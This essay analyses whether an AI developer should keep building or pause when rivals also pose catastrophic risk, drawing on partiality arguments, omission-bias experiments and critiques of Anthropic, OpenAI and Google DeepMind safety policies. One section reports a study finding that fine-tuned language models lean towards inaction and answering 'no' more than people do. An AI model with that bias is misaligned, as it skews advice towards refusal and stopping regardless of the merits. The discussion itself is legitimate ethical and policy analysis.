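Someone who thinks dominance by D's state would be as bad as dominance by its rival prefers a pause, but someone who minds only the rival's dominance prefers to build, even though building makes extinction more likely. On these probabilities, preferring to build requires thinking the rival's dominance worse than that of D's state by more than about 17 points, a sixth of the badness of everyone's death.

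Someone can believe in a gap that large without being partial. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, the moral case for racing assumes that one side's victory would be much better for the world, perhaps because democracies are less likely to abuse such power. If that is true, a citizen of a third country should agree, so if she would see no difference between the two states, belief in the gap probably comes from partiality.

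McMahan describes a dilemma for people who favour their nation because of its virtues. If the virtues are real and widely recognised, foreigners have the same reason to favour that nation, so the reason is impartial. If only the nation's own culture recognises them, there is less reason to think they are virtues. A government that appeals to democracy is offering an impartial reason, and it has to show that its dominance would be democratic for the people it dominated.

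A government that appeals to partiality instead does so where McMahan thinks partiality is weakest. In the table, building raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, which means 380 million more expected deaths among the 7.6 billion people outside D's country. D's compatriots face the same added risk, but in exchange they become less likely to be dominated by a rival.

### Two states that each prefer their own project

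Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, calls a moral theory self-defeating if believing it would lead us to act in ways that set back our own moral aims. This can happen when a theory gives people different aims, as with the two developers' safety teams. In his most extreme case, you and I each have four children in mortal danger, and we can't communicate. Each of us can save either one of our own children or three of the other's. If we both favour our own, we save two children instead of six.

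Parfit says that governments face the same problem when they give priority to their own citizens. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to run an AI project, and neither can influence the other's decision. If one project runs, there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that its owner becomes dominant. If both run, there is a 20% chance of extinction, and each state has a 40% chance of dominance. Each state scores its own dominance as +20, the other's as −30 and extinction as −100. Each cell gives state A's expected score first, then state B's.

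| | B holds back | B runs its project |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −37, 8 |
| A runs its project | 8, −37 | −24, −24 |

A scores higher by running its project whatever B does. It gets 8 rather than 0 if B does not run its own project, and −24 rather than −37 if B does. The same is true for B, so both run their projects and each gets −24. Each has done what best serves its own aims given the other's choice, but both would have achieved their aims better, with a score of 0, if neither had run its project.

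Partiality produces this result. If both states scored either one's dominance at −5, the average of +20 and −30, each would do better by holding back, no matter what the other did. If B held back, A would get 0 by holding back and −14.5 by running. If B ran, A would get −14.5 by holding back and −24 by running.

A government might reply that neglecting its own citizens would be wrong, however badly things turn out when every government favours its own. Parfit answers that this assumes the theory that each should favour their own is correct, which is the point at issue. He proposes that when such a theory is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve the aims it gives each of them. If some people won't cooperate, each person should still stop giving priority to their own side, provided that enough others do the same. "Enough" means the smallest number whose restraint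 leaves even their own people better off than if everyone had favoured their own side.

With two states, that number is two, so Parfit's revision tells A to hold back if it believes B will too, but it doesn't tell A to hold back alone and accept −37. This gives both states a reason to make their restraint visible, for instance by allowing inspections. Parfit accepts that a parent who loves her children may be unable to stop putting them first in an emergency. But he thinks governments ought to be able to stop putting their own citizens first when that would be better for the citizens of every country.

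### Thinking oneself the safer developer

Self-trust is different from partiality. A partial developer prefers its own project even if every project is equally dangerous, whereas a self-trusting one believes its own is less dangerous. Evidence can refute that belief, but not the partial developer's preference.

Suppose three developers each think that their own system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that each of the others' systems carries 20%. At most one of them can be right about all three systems, and perhaps none is. Now suppose D, one of the three, knows that exactly one is right but has no evidence that it is more likely to be right than the others. D has a one in three chance of having the 10% system, so it should put its own system's risk at about 16.7%, the average of one 10% and two 20%s. If the rivals' figures stay as they are in the original example, building now carries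 a total risk of 21.7%, so pausing is safer at 20%. Keeping those figures fixed probably favours building, because whenever D doesn't have the 10% system, one of its rivals does.

Building would carry the lower risk only if D were more than 50% confident that it is the safe developer. An internal review can't justify that confidence if every company's internal review finds that company the safest, because D would have received the same favourable finding whether or not it was true.

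An outside audit could do better. Suppose an auditor passes the safe developer 80% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. If D passes, its chance of being the safe one rises from one in three to one in two, which is only the break-even point. Passing a second audit with the same pass rates and independent errors would raise the chance to two in three and lower the total risk of building to about 18.3%.

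Useful evidence would have to come from tests that D can't choose or edit and that evaluators also apply to its rivals. D's earlier predictions about how its models would misbehave are also relevant, if outsiders can compare them with what happened. So are delays that cost it revenue, though these show how much it was willing to give up, not whether its precautions worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents with their own agents in 2026, but incident records are harder to interpret because a company that searches more thoroughly for incidents will find more.

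D should start from the average for the field and move away from it only as far as such evidence justifies. It knows its own precautions in detail but sees its rivals' mainly from outside, so it can easily assume that a precaution it doesn't know about doesn't exist. Group loyalty may add to the error. McMahan mentions experiments in which people were told that they belonged to a group that overestimated the number of dots on a screen. They favoured other members of that group, even when they didn't actually belong to it. He also observes that a culture that shapes a national character tends to teach people to admire that character. A company that hires people who already believe in its approach to safety should expect a similar effect.

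Developers may still differ in how dangerous they are. A sober driver and a drunk one may each claim to be the safer driver, but the sober one can be more than 50% confident, because he knows how much he has had to drink. Likewise, a developer that tests each model for six months and knows that its rivals test for a week has a reason for confidence that they lack. A general rule that developers should be modest about their own safety could even do harm, because careful developers would be the most likely to follow it, and if they all withdrew, only careless ones would be left.

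That is a good argument against dismissing every claim to be safer. But a careless developer can make the same argument, and may believe it just as sincerely. A developer that relies on it therefore needs to point to a difference that others can check, as a breath test can check a driver's claim to be sober. Even if D showed that its system carries a 10% risk and a rival's carries 20%, that would not establish that building lowers the total risk. If D had no influence on its rivals, the total risk if it built would be 28%, however justified its confidence in its own system.

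## Checking the judgement against experiments on omission and replacement

Even with accurate risk estimates, D can make two opposite mistakes. It may judge harmful inaction too leniently, which favours pausing, or it may excuse harmful action because someone else would have done the same, which favours building. Experimenters have found both tendencies but measured them in different ways, so D can't assume that they cancel out.

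### How strongly people favour inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm more leniently when it results from an omission than from an action. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, who is about to play tennis against Ivan Lendl. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Lendl orders it. John wants Lendl to be ill in every version, yet 37 students (65%) rated his silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral.

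Some of them may have thought that speaking up showed a stronger intention. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 33 students who considered John's intention the same either way, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse. The tendency was weaker but remained, though the experimenters had also changed the story in other ways.

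Another of their experiments uses the same totals as D's example. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment prevents that damage but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight students rated treating and doing nothing from the point of view of a physician, a patient and a public health official. Of the 144 comparisons, 19 (13%) favoured doing nothing, although it was riskier. When the experimenters swapped the two risks, only 3 comparisons favoured treating, which was then the riskier option.

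So most of these students would accept a risk of doing harm to lower the total risk to the same people. Someone would prefer the untreated infection only if they gave harm from the treatment more than 1.33 times the weight of harm from the infection (20 divided by 15). But the patient had left the decision to the physician, and nobody has left the decision to D.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, found more resistance. They told 53 students that a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent it but kill some children through side effects. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should make vaccination compulsory. Twenty-three per cent would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine, and only 9% would accept 9 or more in 10,000.

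The experiments show that many people give extra weight to harm they do, but the weights implied by their answers vary too widely to give D a figure for *w*, the weight it gives to a catastrophe from its own system. In a second experiment, students would on average vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000, compared with 10 for the disease. That implies a weight of about 1.8, just above D's break-even value of 1.5. Another 40 students were asked how many children the disease would have to kill before they would vaccinate. If the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584, which implies a weight of about 258. If it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, which implies a weight of about 11. A few very large answers could have raised these last two averages.

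Ritov and Baron also found that people become more reluctant to act when someone points out what they don't know. In one version, only 100 in 10,000 children were vulnerable to the vaccine, and no test could identify them. The overall death rate was unchanged, but the average death rate students would accept when vaccinating their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. Telling students about a similar group vulnerable to the disease had no significant effect. D could make the same mistake by treating every unanswered question about its own system as a reason not to build, while ignoring equally important questions about its rivals' systems. If the 10% estimate already allows for what D doesn't know, D shouldn't count its ignorance again.

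### Replications and criticisms

In the tennis experiment, each student compared all the versions. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated it with 313 Americans recruited online, each of whom read only one version of the story. The study also used a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Participants rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations in the first story and 0.47 in the second, effects that psychologists usually call small to medium. Participants also thought that people who acted had intended the harm more, so some of the difference may reflect a reasonable inference about motives.

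*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. The paper found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

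D has a decision to make, so the weaker effect is the relevant one, and even that may not apply to a chief executive. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, towards acting. A chief executive who was mainly responsible for a decision to pause might also feel that she was acting, since she would have to cancel planned training runs.

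The preference for inaction may not be a mistake. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that earlier studies had not convincingly shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which people who showed more omission bias in hypothetical vaccination choices were less likely to take a free flu vaccination. The tendency therefore affects real behaviour, but *Nudging Immunity* adds that it isn't necessarily irrational and that people might still hold it after careful reflection.

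Spranca and colleagues call the preference a bias partly because they accept Bennett's view that the difference between acts and omissions doesn't matter morally in itself. The experiments alone can't settle whether the preference is a bias, because a follower of Quinn could accept all the data and still say that the students who judged the recommendation more harshly were right.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) propose in *The omission strategy* that people may also choose inaction because they expect less blame for it. They tested this with a game in which one player divides money and can let a selfish default stand. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports that players let the default stand more often when somebody could punish them. Its own experiment, on passive and active generosity, found no omission effect in people's choices. If D prefers to pause mainly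 because it expects less criticism, that is a reason to doubt its motives, but pausing could still be right.

### Losses, missed gains and the disease problem

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a problem that critics have used against intuitions about doing and allowing. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a disease will kill 600 people unless someone intervenes, and two groups of respondents choose between the same two treatment plans in different words:

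| Wording | Certain plan | Risky plan | Chose the certain plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One in three chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One in three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 | 22% |

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the wording can change which of the two they see. Critics of the doctrine of doing and allowing make a further argument:

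1. People see being killed as losing a life, and see not being rescued as missing the chance to gain one.
2. They may therefore judge killing more harshly only because they mind losses more.
3. Whether they see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain can depend on its description, which is morally irrelevant.
4. So the intuitions that support the doctrine are unreliable.

Kamm replies to the second step with a case in which everyone faces a loss. Five healthy people need anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches town, and they can reach the hospital in time only if their driver runs over a healthy person who is blocking the road. The five would lose their lives just as he would, yet it still seems wrong to run him over. So loss aversion can't be the only reason killing seems worse than letting die.

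She also denies that wording affects the correct use of the distinction. On her account, except in cases of overdetermination, the baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, however anyone describes it. Colombo objects that this presupposes a particular account of doing and allowing. He still defends the intuitions as generally trustworthy, even if wording influences people in borderline cases. In later work he treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm. He thinks it works well in standard cases and less well in unusual or underdescribed ones.

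Colombo's reply defends the doctrine better than it defends D's judgement. Pushing someone under water is a standard case. D's case is not standard, because building risks everyone's death in order to reduce the risk that the same people face from other companies. So D should put more trust in its intuition that killing is worse than letting die, and less in its intuition about how much worse it is to build than to pause.

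The disease problem may also exaggerate how much wording usually matters. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on moral judgement, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same facts positively or negatively. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. It is therefore worth checking whether wording has swayed a close judgement, but wording is unlikely to explain a strong and widely shared one.

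### When disapproval decides the classification

D is supposed to classify building and pausing before deciding which is worse. Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that people's moral views affect whether they call someone's behaviour doing or allowing. The researchers didn't regard this as a special problem for the distinction, since moral views also affect what people call a cause or an intentional act.

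This is a problem for anyone who uses the classification as evidence, because an adviser who already disapproves of pausing may describe it as "taking away the world's protection", classify it as doing harm, and then cite that classification as a reason against pausing. D could guard against this by asking people who don't know its plans or the total risks to classify a plain description of the events.

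D should also let people choose a third answer, enabling harm, alongside doing and allowing it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) found that people treat enabling harm as distinct from both, which supports the philosophers who put the removal of barriers in its own category. If D offered only two answers, people who saw a pause as removing a barrier would have to choose one they thought was wrong. But people's answers can't prove that the category matters morally, because common opinion may be wrong.

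In *Causal superseding*, Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found that people consider someone less of a cause of an outcome when another person involved has broken a norm. The effect appeared when the outcome needed both people's contributions, but not when either contribution alone would have been enough. A developer whose published method helped a reckless rival may therefore look less responsible than one whose method helped a careful rival, even if both developers behaved the same way. D should judge its decision to publish by what it knew at the time, including how reckless its rivals were likely to be.

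### Whether people behave worse when someone else would do the harm

Ritov and Baron's vaccination study included a version in which every child the vaccine killed would have died of the disease anyway. The share of students who would accept the highest vaccine death rate rose from 9% to 47%. The change was reasonable, because the vaccine no longer killed any child who would otherwise have lived. This reasoning doesn't apply to D's system, since most of the people it killed would have lived if D had paused.

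Spranca and colleagues tested the excuse more directly. They asked 27 students to imagine being a soldier who avoids a dangerous mission by making sure a radio message doesn't arrive. Fourteen (52%) thought it was worse to block the antenna by standing next to it than to leave it pointing the wrong way. The soldier does nothing in either case, but in the second the message would have failed to arrive even if he had been elsewhere. In another story, a witness gets the wrong driver charged by lying to the police, either alone or alongside a second witness who also lies. Only four students thought lying alone was worse. So these students were much more willing to excuse someone for harm that would have happened even if that person had been absent than for harm that somebody else was also helping to cause.

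People may be less strict when they have money to gain. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants choose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. About 46% of those who decided alone took the money. When a buyer and a seller could bargain over the mouse's life, about 72% of sellers agreed to its death for 10 euros or less. Traders may have told themselves that somebody else would make the deal if they didn't, but the experiment doesn't separate this explanation from two others, that they shared the guilt with their partner or that they learned from others that such deals were normal.

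Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later questioned whether markets cause moral behaviour to decline, because they found a similar decline when people made the same kind of choice repeatedly without a market. Their result weakens the claim that competition itself corrupts people, though developers also make the same choice repeatedly, with each new model.

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested replacement more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants each chose alone between taking money and saving the life of one mouse. Others chose in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if any member took the money. More people took the money in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter largely explained the difference. The effect also appeared when the choice concerned a charitable donation instead of mice.

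Members of these groups had much better grounds for the excuse than D has. If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of taking the money, there was only about a 1% chance that none of them would, so one person's refusal would almost never have saved the mice. In the example, by contrast, a pause leaves an 80% chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. The experiment shows that people act on the belief that their choice makes no difference, but this doesn't establish that D would be right to believe it.

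Delegation is another way to avoid blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let participants divide money fairly or unfairly, or delegate the choice to someone else. When the delegate chose the unfair division, those who lost out mostly punished the delegate and not the person who had delegated. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by Coffman in which the intermediary had to carry out the selfish decision. Observers still punished people less for using the intermediary than for taking the money directly, although they had determined the result either way.

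These findings suggest that D might escape some blame if it sold its project, as in the earlier test of its motives. They are less relevant to an ordinary pause, because D doesn't appoint its rivals or tell them what to do.

### Asking a language model

A developer who asks a large language model for a less biased opinion may get one that is more biased towards inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with getting the best result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

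A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the question asked about stopping something or continuing it. Cheung and her co-authors compared models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of both biases.

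They tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Developers have since released much more capable models, but these may still have the same biases, so D would have to test whichever model it consulted. D could ask "Should we build?" in one conversation and "Should we pause?" in another, giving the same figures in both. If the model answered "no" to both, D couldn't use its advice.

### Three checks

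Experiments can't show whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Most people may believe it is and be wrong, but explaining why they believe it doesn't prove them wrong. However, a judge whose answer changes when nothing morally relevant has changed has made a mistake on any view, and D can look for such mistakes.

D can check its judgement by imagining that a rival sends it the example with the names reversed. D should ask what the rival is permitted to do, not what D would like it to do, because those answers can differ on an agent-relative ranking. If D thinks that it is permitted to build but the rival is not, it needs to identify a difference between them that outsiders can verify. This check can expose favouritism but not omission bias, because omission bias could lead D to tell both companies to pause.

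**Reword losses as missed gains.** D can write two descriptions of its options that contain the same information, including whose system would be the source:

- Building carries a 15% chance that nearly everyone dies, and D's system accounts for two-thirds of that risk. Pausing carries a 20% chance, all of it from rivals.
- Building gives nearly everyone an 85% chance of surviving, and D's system accounts for two-thirds of the remaining risk. Pausing gives them an 80% chance, and all the remaining risk comes from rivals.

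Both versions should include the source, because otherwise a change of mind might be a response to the missing fact rather than to the wording. Each member should read both versions and explain any change of mind. D would learn little by giving each half of its board a different version, because it would need more than 300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

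**D can test its excuse by imagining a rival using it.** If a rival's system killed a thousand people and the rival said that D would soon have released something just as dangerous, D would want to know how likely that was and whether the same people would have died. Even with good answers, D would probably still hold the rival responsible for what the rival's system did. D should expect others to treat its own excuse the same way.

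D can apply the same check to an excuse for inaction. Suppose a rival shuts down a system that had been protecting people, then says it only allowed the deaths that followed. D would probably reject this excuse if the rival shut the system down just to save money, but would take it much more seriously if the system was as dangerous as D's own. D could ask others to judge its own pause in the same way.

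## Testing the reasons developers have published

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy that would probably have required D to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

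This was a limit on the risk from Anthropic's own systems. A 10% chance of killing nearly everyone can't be acceptable, so D would have had to pause, even though pausing raises the total risk to 20%. The 2025 policy allowed an exception. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate.

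Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the commitment with two lists. One contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and the other contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

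Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this argument almost word for word. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it to.

### The broken promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the new policy when it was announced: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, according to which the highest standard of security against theft is "currently not possible".

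Anthropic could have kept its old commitment despite these reasons, because a company that promises not to train a model without certain safeguards can always keep its promise by not training the model. But Anthropic might not have been able to both keep the promise and stay at the frontier. Its case therefore depends on the claim that leaving the frontier would make the world less safe.

Critics objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Anthropic can reply that it always said it would revise the policy, and that it did so openly before reaching the strictest requirements. But a promise to stop when continuing becomes too dangerous is worth little if the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches.

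In the example, building prevents 400 million expected deaths compared with pausing, and a broken promise could hardly outweigh that by itself. It matters more for its effect on rivals' trust. If D has withdrawn an earlier commitment, a rival deciding whether to match D's pause has less reason to believe that D will keep to it. This lowers *r*, the chance that a pause leads every rival to stop.

### Two arguments about rivals

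Anthropic requires extra analysis whenever it relies on what it calls marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Such an argument doesn't show that Anthropic lowers the total risk by building its systems.

If D had no influence on its rivals' risk, building would raise the total risk from 20% to 28%, as calculated earlier. Only the benefits of AI could justify the extra 8 percentage points, and those benefits would have to outweigh 640 million expected deaths.

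The policy allows such a justification. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic therefore ranks outcomes agent-neutrally, but it counts benefits as well as catastrophes, so it could in principle judge that the benefits outweigh a higher total risk.

The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is a different argument. It holds only if Anthropic's presence reduces the danger from its rivals, in which case some of that danger is avoidable. A developer that uses both arguments has to say which part of the risk from its rivals it can influence.

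Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced rivals and lawmakers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. GovAI says that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But writing a framework is much easier for a company than stopping work, so this doesn't show that a rival would match a pause. It also doesn't show that Anthropic has to keep building to retain its influence. If rivals copied Anthropic's commitment to pause, they may also follow it in withdrawing that commitment.

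The conclusion depends on the first step of the judgement, estimating the risks of building and of pausing. Evidence could overturn the conclusion by showing that other developers would slow down if Anthropic stopped, or that safety research would continue nearly as well without a frontier model.

### Safeguards against using rivals as an excuse

A developer allowed to cite its rivals' conduct as a reason to continue will be tempted to do so whenever stopping is expensive. To guard against this, Anthropic must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. Under this rule, D would have to publish the 10% risk from its own system as well as the five-point reduction. A report that relies on marginal risk analysis must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public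 and encourage regulation.

If that analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. All of them are connected with Anthropic. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information a reader would need, or when the trust asks for one. Nothing in the policy makes rivals take the same tests, so it does little to test Anthropic's belief that it is the safer developer.

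Anthropic does commit itself to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

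In the example, D has dangerous rivals and no clear lead, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to pause.

Suppose D and an equally advanced rival both adopted these terms, and neither could show that its systems were safe. Neither would be in the lead, and neither would face a competitor with strong safety measures, so both could continue. If both were already safe, each would have to stay safe. The commitments can therefore only preserve a good situation that already exists. The demand for strong evidence makes this worse, because a careful rival triggers the second commitment only if it can prove that it is careful.

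The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a narrower clause. OpenAI could lower its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of a forecast. OpenAI also had to find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

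The clause has two weaknesses. If a very careless company releases a system, being safer than that company is a low standard. Also, several developers could each make an adjustment too small to count as meaningful but together raise the risk a good deal, just as Glover's bandits each take one bean.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field uses them, and that whether the company adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind gave itself more freedom than OpenAI did, because it attached no test like OpenAI's to that statement.

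| Policy | Ranking | Main safeguard | Premise that evidence could overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Agent-neutral, including benefits | Publishes its own risk; board and trust approve | A lone pause would leave less careful developers to set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Agent-neutral, with a minimum standard for itself | Confirms the rival's conduct, announces the change and stays safer than the rival | Weaker safeguards would add little to the total risk |
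| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Agent-neutral | No specific test | Safeguards adopted alone do little good |

Whether a safeguard does any good when only one developer adopts it depends on the danger. Someone who wants to build a weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so if a rival has released an unprotected model, D's refusal to help may save nobody. But a system that might turn against people by itself is dangerous no matter how many others exist, so D's safeguards still reduce the total risk when nobody else has any. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better reason to relax rules about misuse than rules about losing control. A clause about rivals would be harder to abuse if it treated the two dangers separately.

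### Amodei's case against stopping

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Evaluators could use that access to check whether a company is keeping its commitments, but this wouldn't slow development.

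The essay gives a reason for slowing down alone, but not for stopping alone, since Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying existing models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for the extra time to be useful.

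D could use extra time to make its own system safer even if nobody else slowed down. Suppose a slower schedule halved the risk from D's system to 5%, while D's weaker influence let the rivals' contribution rise from 5% to 9%. The total would be 14%, slightly better than building at full speed and much better than pausing. Anthropic has since taken some steps of this kind. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed its next model, and will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

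In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. It may be infeasible to make every developer stop, but Anthropic can stop its own work whenever it chooses. He therefore needs to show that pausing alone would be undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely.

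The first reason is stronger against a national pause than against a pause by one company. Given the leads Amodei describes, other American companies would probably still be ahead of Chinese ones if Anthropic stopped alone. He also supports other ways of protecting that lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft.

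The second reason has a similar limit. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but if one company pauses, the others can still pursue those cures. Society loses only the difference that company would have made.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On an agent-neutral ranking, Anthropic should stop much sooner. If the example's other figures stay the same, a developer that puts its system's risk at 16% would make everyone less safe by building it, even though it believes the system would probably be safe.

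His main claim is that a company run on Anthropic's principles could reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Even if Anthropic has done so, it doesn't follow that continuing is safer than stopping now. Suppose the risk would have been 25% if D had never existed, and is 15% if D builds. If D's published research and the example it set would keep the risk at 12% after a pause, D has made the world safer but should now stop. A developer can also have made the world more dangerous and still lower the risk by building. In the earlier example of a developer that helped to start the race, the risk would have been 12% without D, but pausing now would leave it at 20%, which is higher than if D builds.

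Amodei says his "Race to the Top" is meant to work by getting rivals to copy Anthropic's good practices, not by hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate, so rivals that copied both its practices and its speed could become more dangerous. He also points out that Amodei accepts that a company can influence others without being in first place.

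In the example, this objection succeeds if D's presence leaves the rivals contributing more than 10%. Amodei's evidence about recruitment isn't enough to establish whether it does. Mowshowitz worries that candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get a job at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Even if the candidates are sincere, their effect on other companies' practices must be weighed against Anthropic's effect on how fast those companies work.

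Amodei's argument therefore depends on the same estimate as Anthropic's policy, and evidence about what makes rivals speed up could overturn it. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he also says that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying new AI laws shouldn't protect them. On his view, Anthropic would still be liable if its carelessness led its own system to cause a disaster, even if building AI had lowered the total risk.

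### Working for a developer one thinks nobody should need

Carlsmith goes further than Amodei in criticising the situation he is joining. In November 2025 he said that only the prospect of others building superintelligence could justify developing it now, and that no private company should impose such a risk on everyone, but he denied that Anthropic should therefore shut down.

These views are consistent because they concern different decisions. A regulator might be able to stop every developer, but Anthropic can stop only itself. Someone can want a law that would close a company and still think the company does more good than harm until the law exists.

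One objection is that each developer should follow the policy it wants all developers to follow. On this view, if Carlsmith wants everyone to stop, Anthropic should stop. But a policy can include conditions, as Glover's discussion of universalising suggests. D might want every developer to stop if the others verifiably stop, and otherwise to build only if building lowers the total risk. D can follow that policy even while its rivals build.

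Every developer could follow the conditional policy without any of them stopping, because each would be waiting for the others. To avoid this, D would need to add a duty to take a first step, such as opening its records to inspectors or offering to stop on a stated date if its rivals agree. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's reasoning therefore has to ask whether a developer is trying to change the circumstances that excuse its conduct.

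His conclusion depends on the estimate of the two risks and on the claim that Anthropic's presence protects people. Evidence that the company mainly speeds up the race, or that its safety researchers could do nearly as valuable work elsewhere, would overturn it.

Commenters on posts by Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, raised a more direct challenge when they argued about whether building AI is like murder if others would do it anyway. The comparison is correct in that D would have killed the people its system killed, just as Franz kills his prisoner even though Hans would have taken Franz's place.

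But murder normally involves an intention to kill, or something close to it, and D is trying to reduce the chance that anyone dies. The comparison is therefore a good objection to a developer that denies responsibility by pointing to its rivals, but it doesn't show that building is impermissible when it lowers everyone's risk. The weak point in the defence of building is the claim that a catastrophe would happen "anyway", because in the example a rival is far from certain to cause one.

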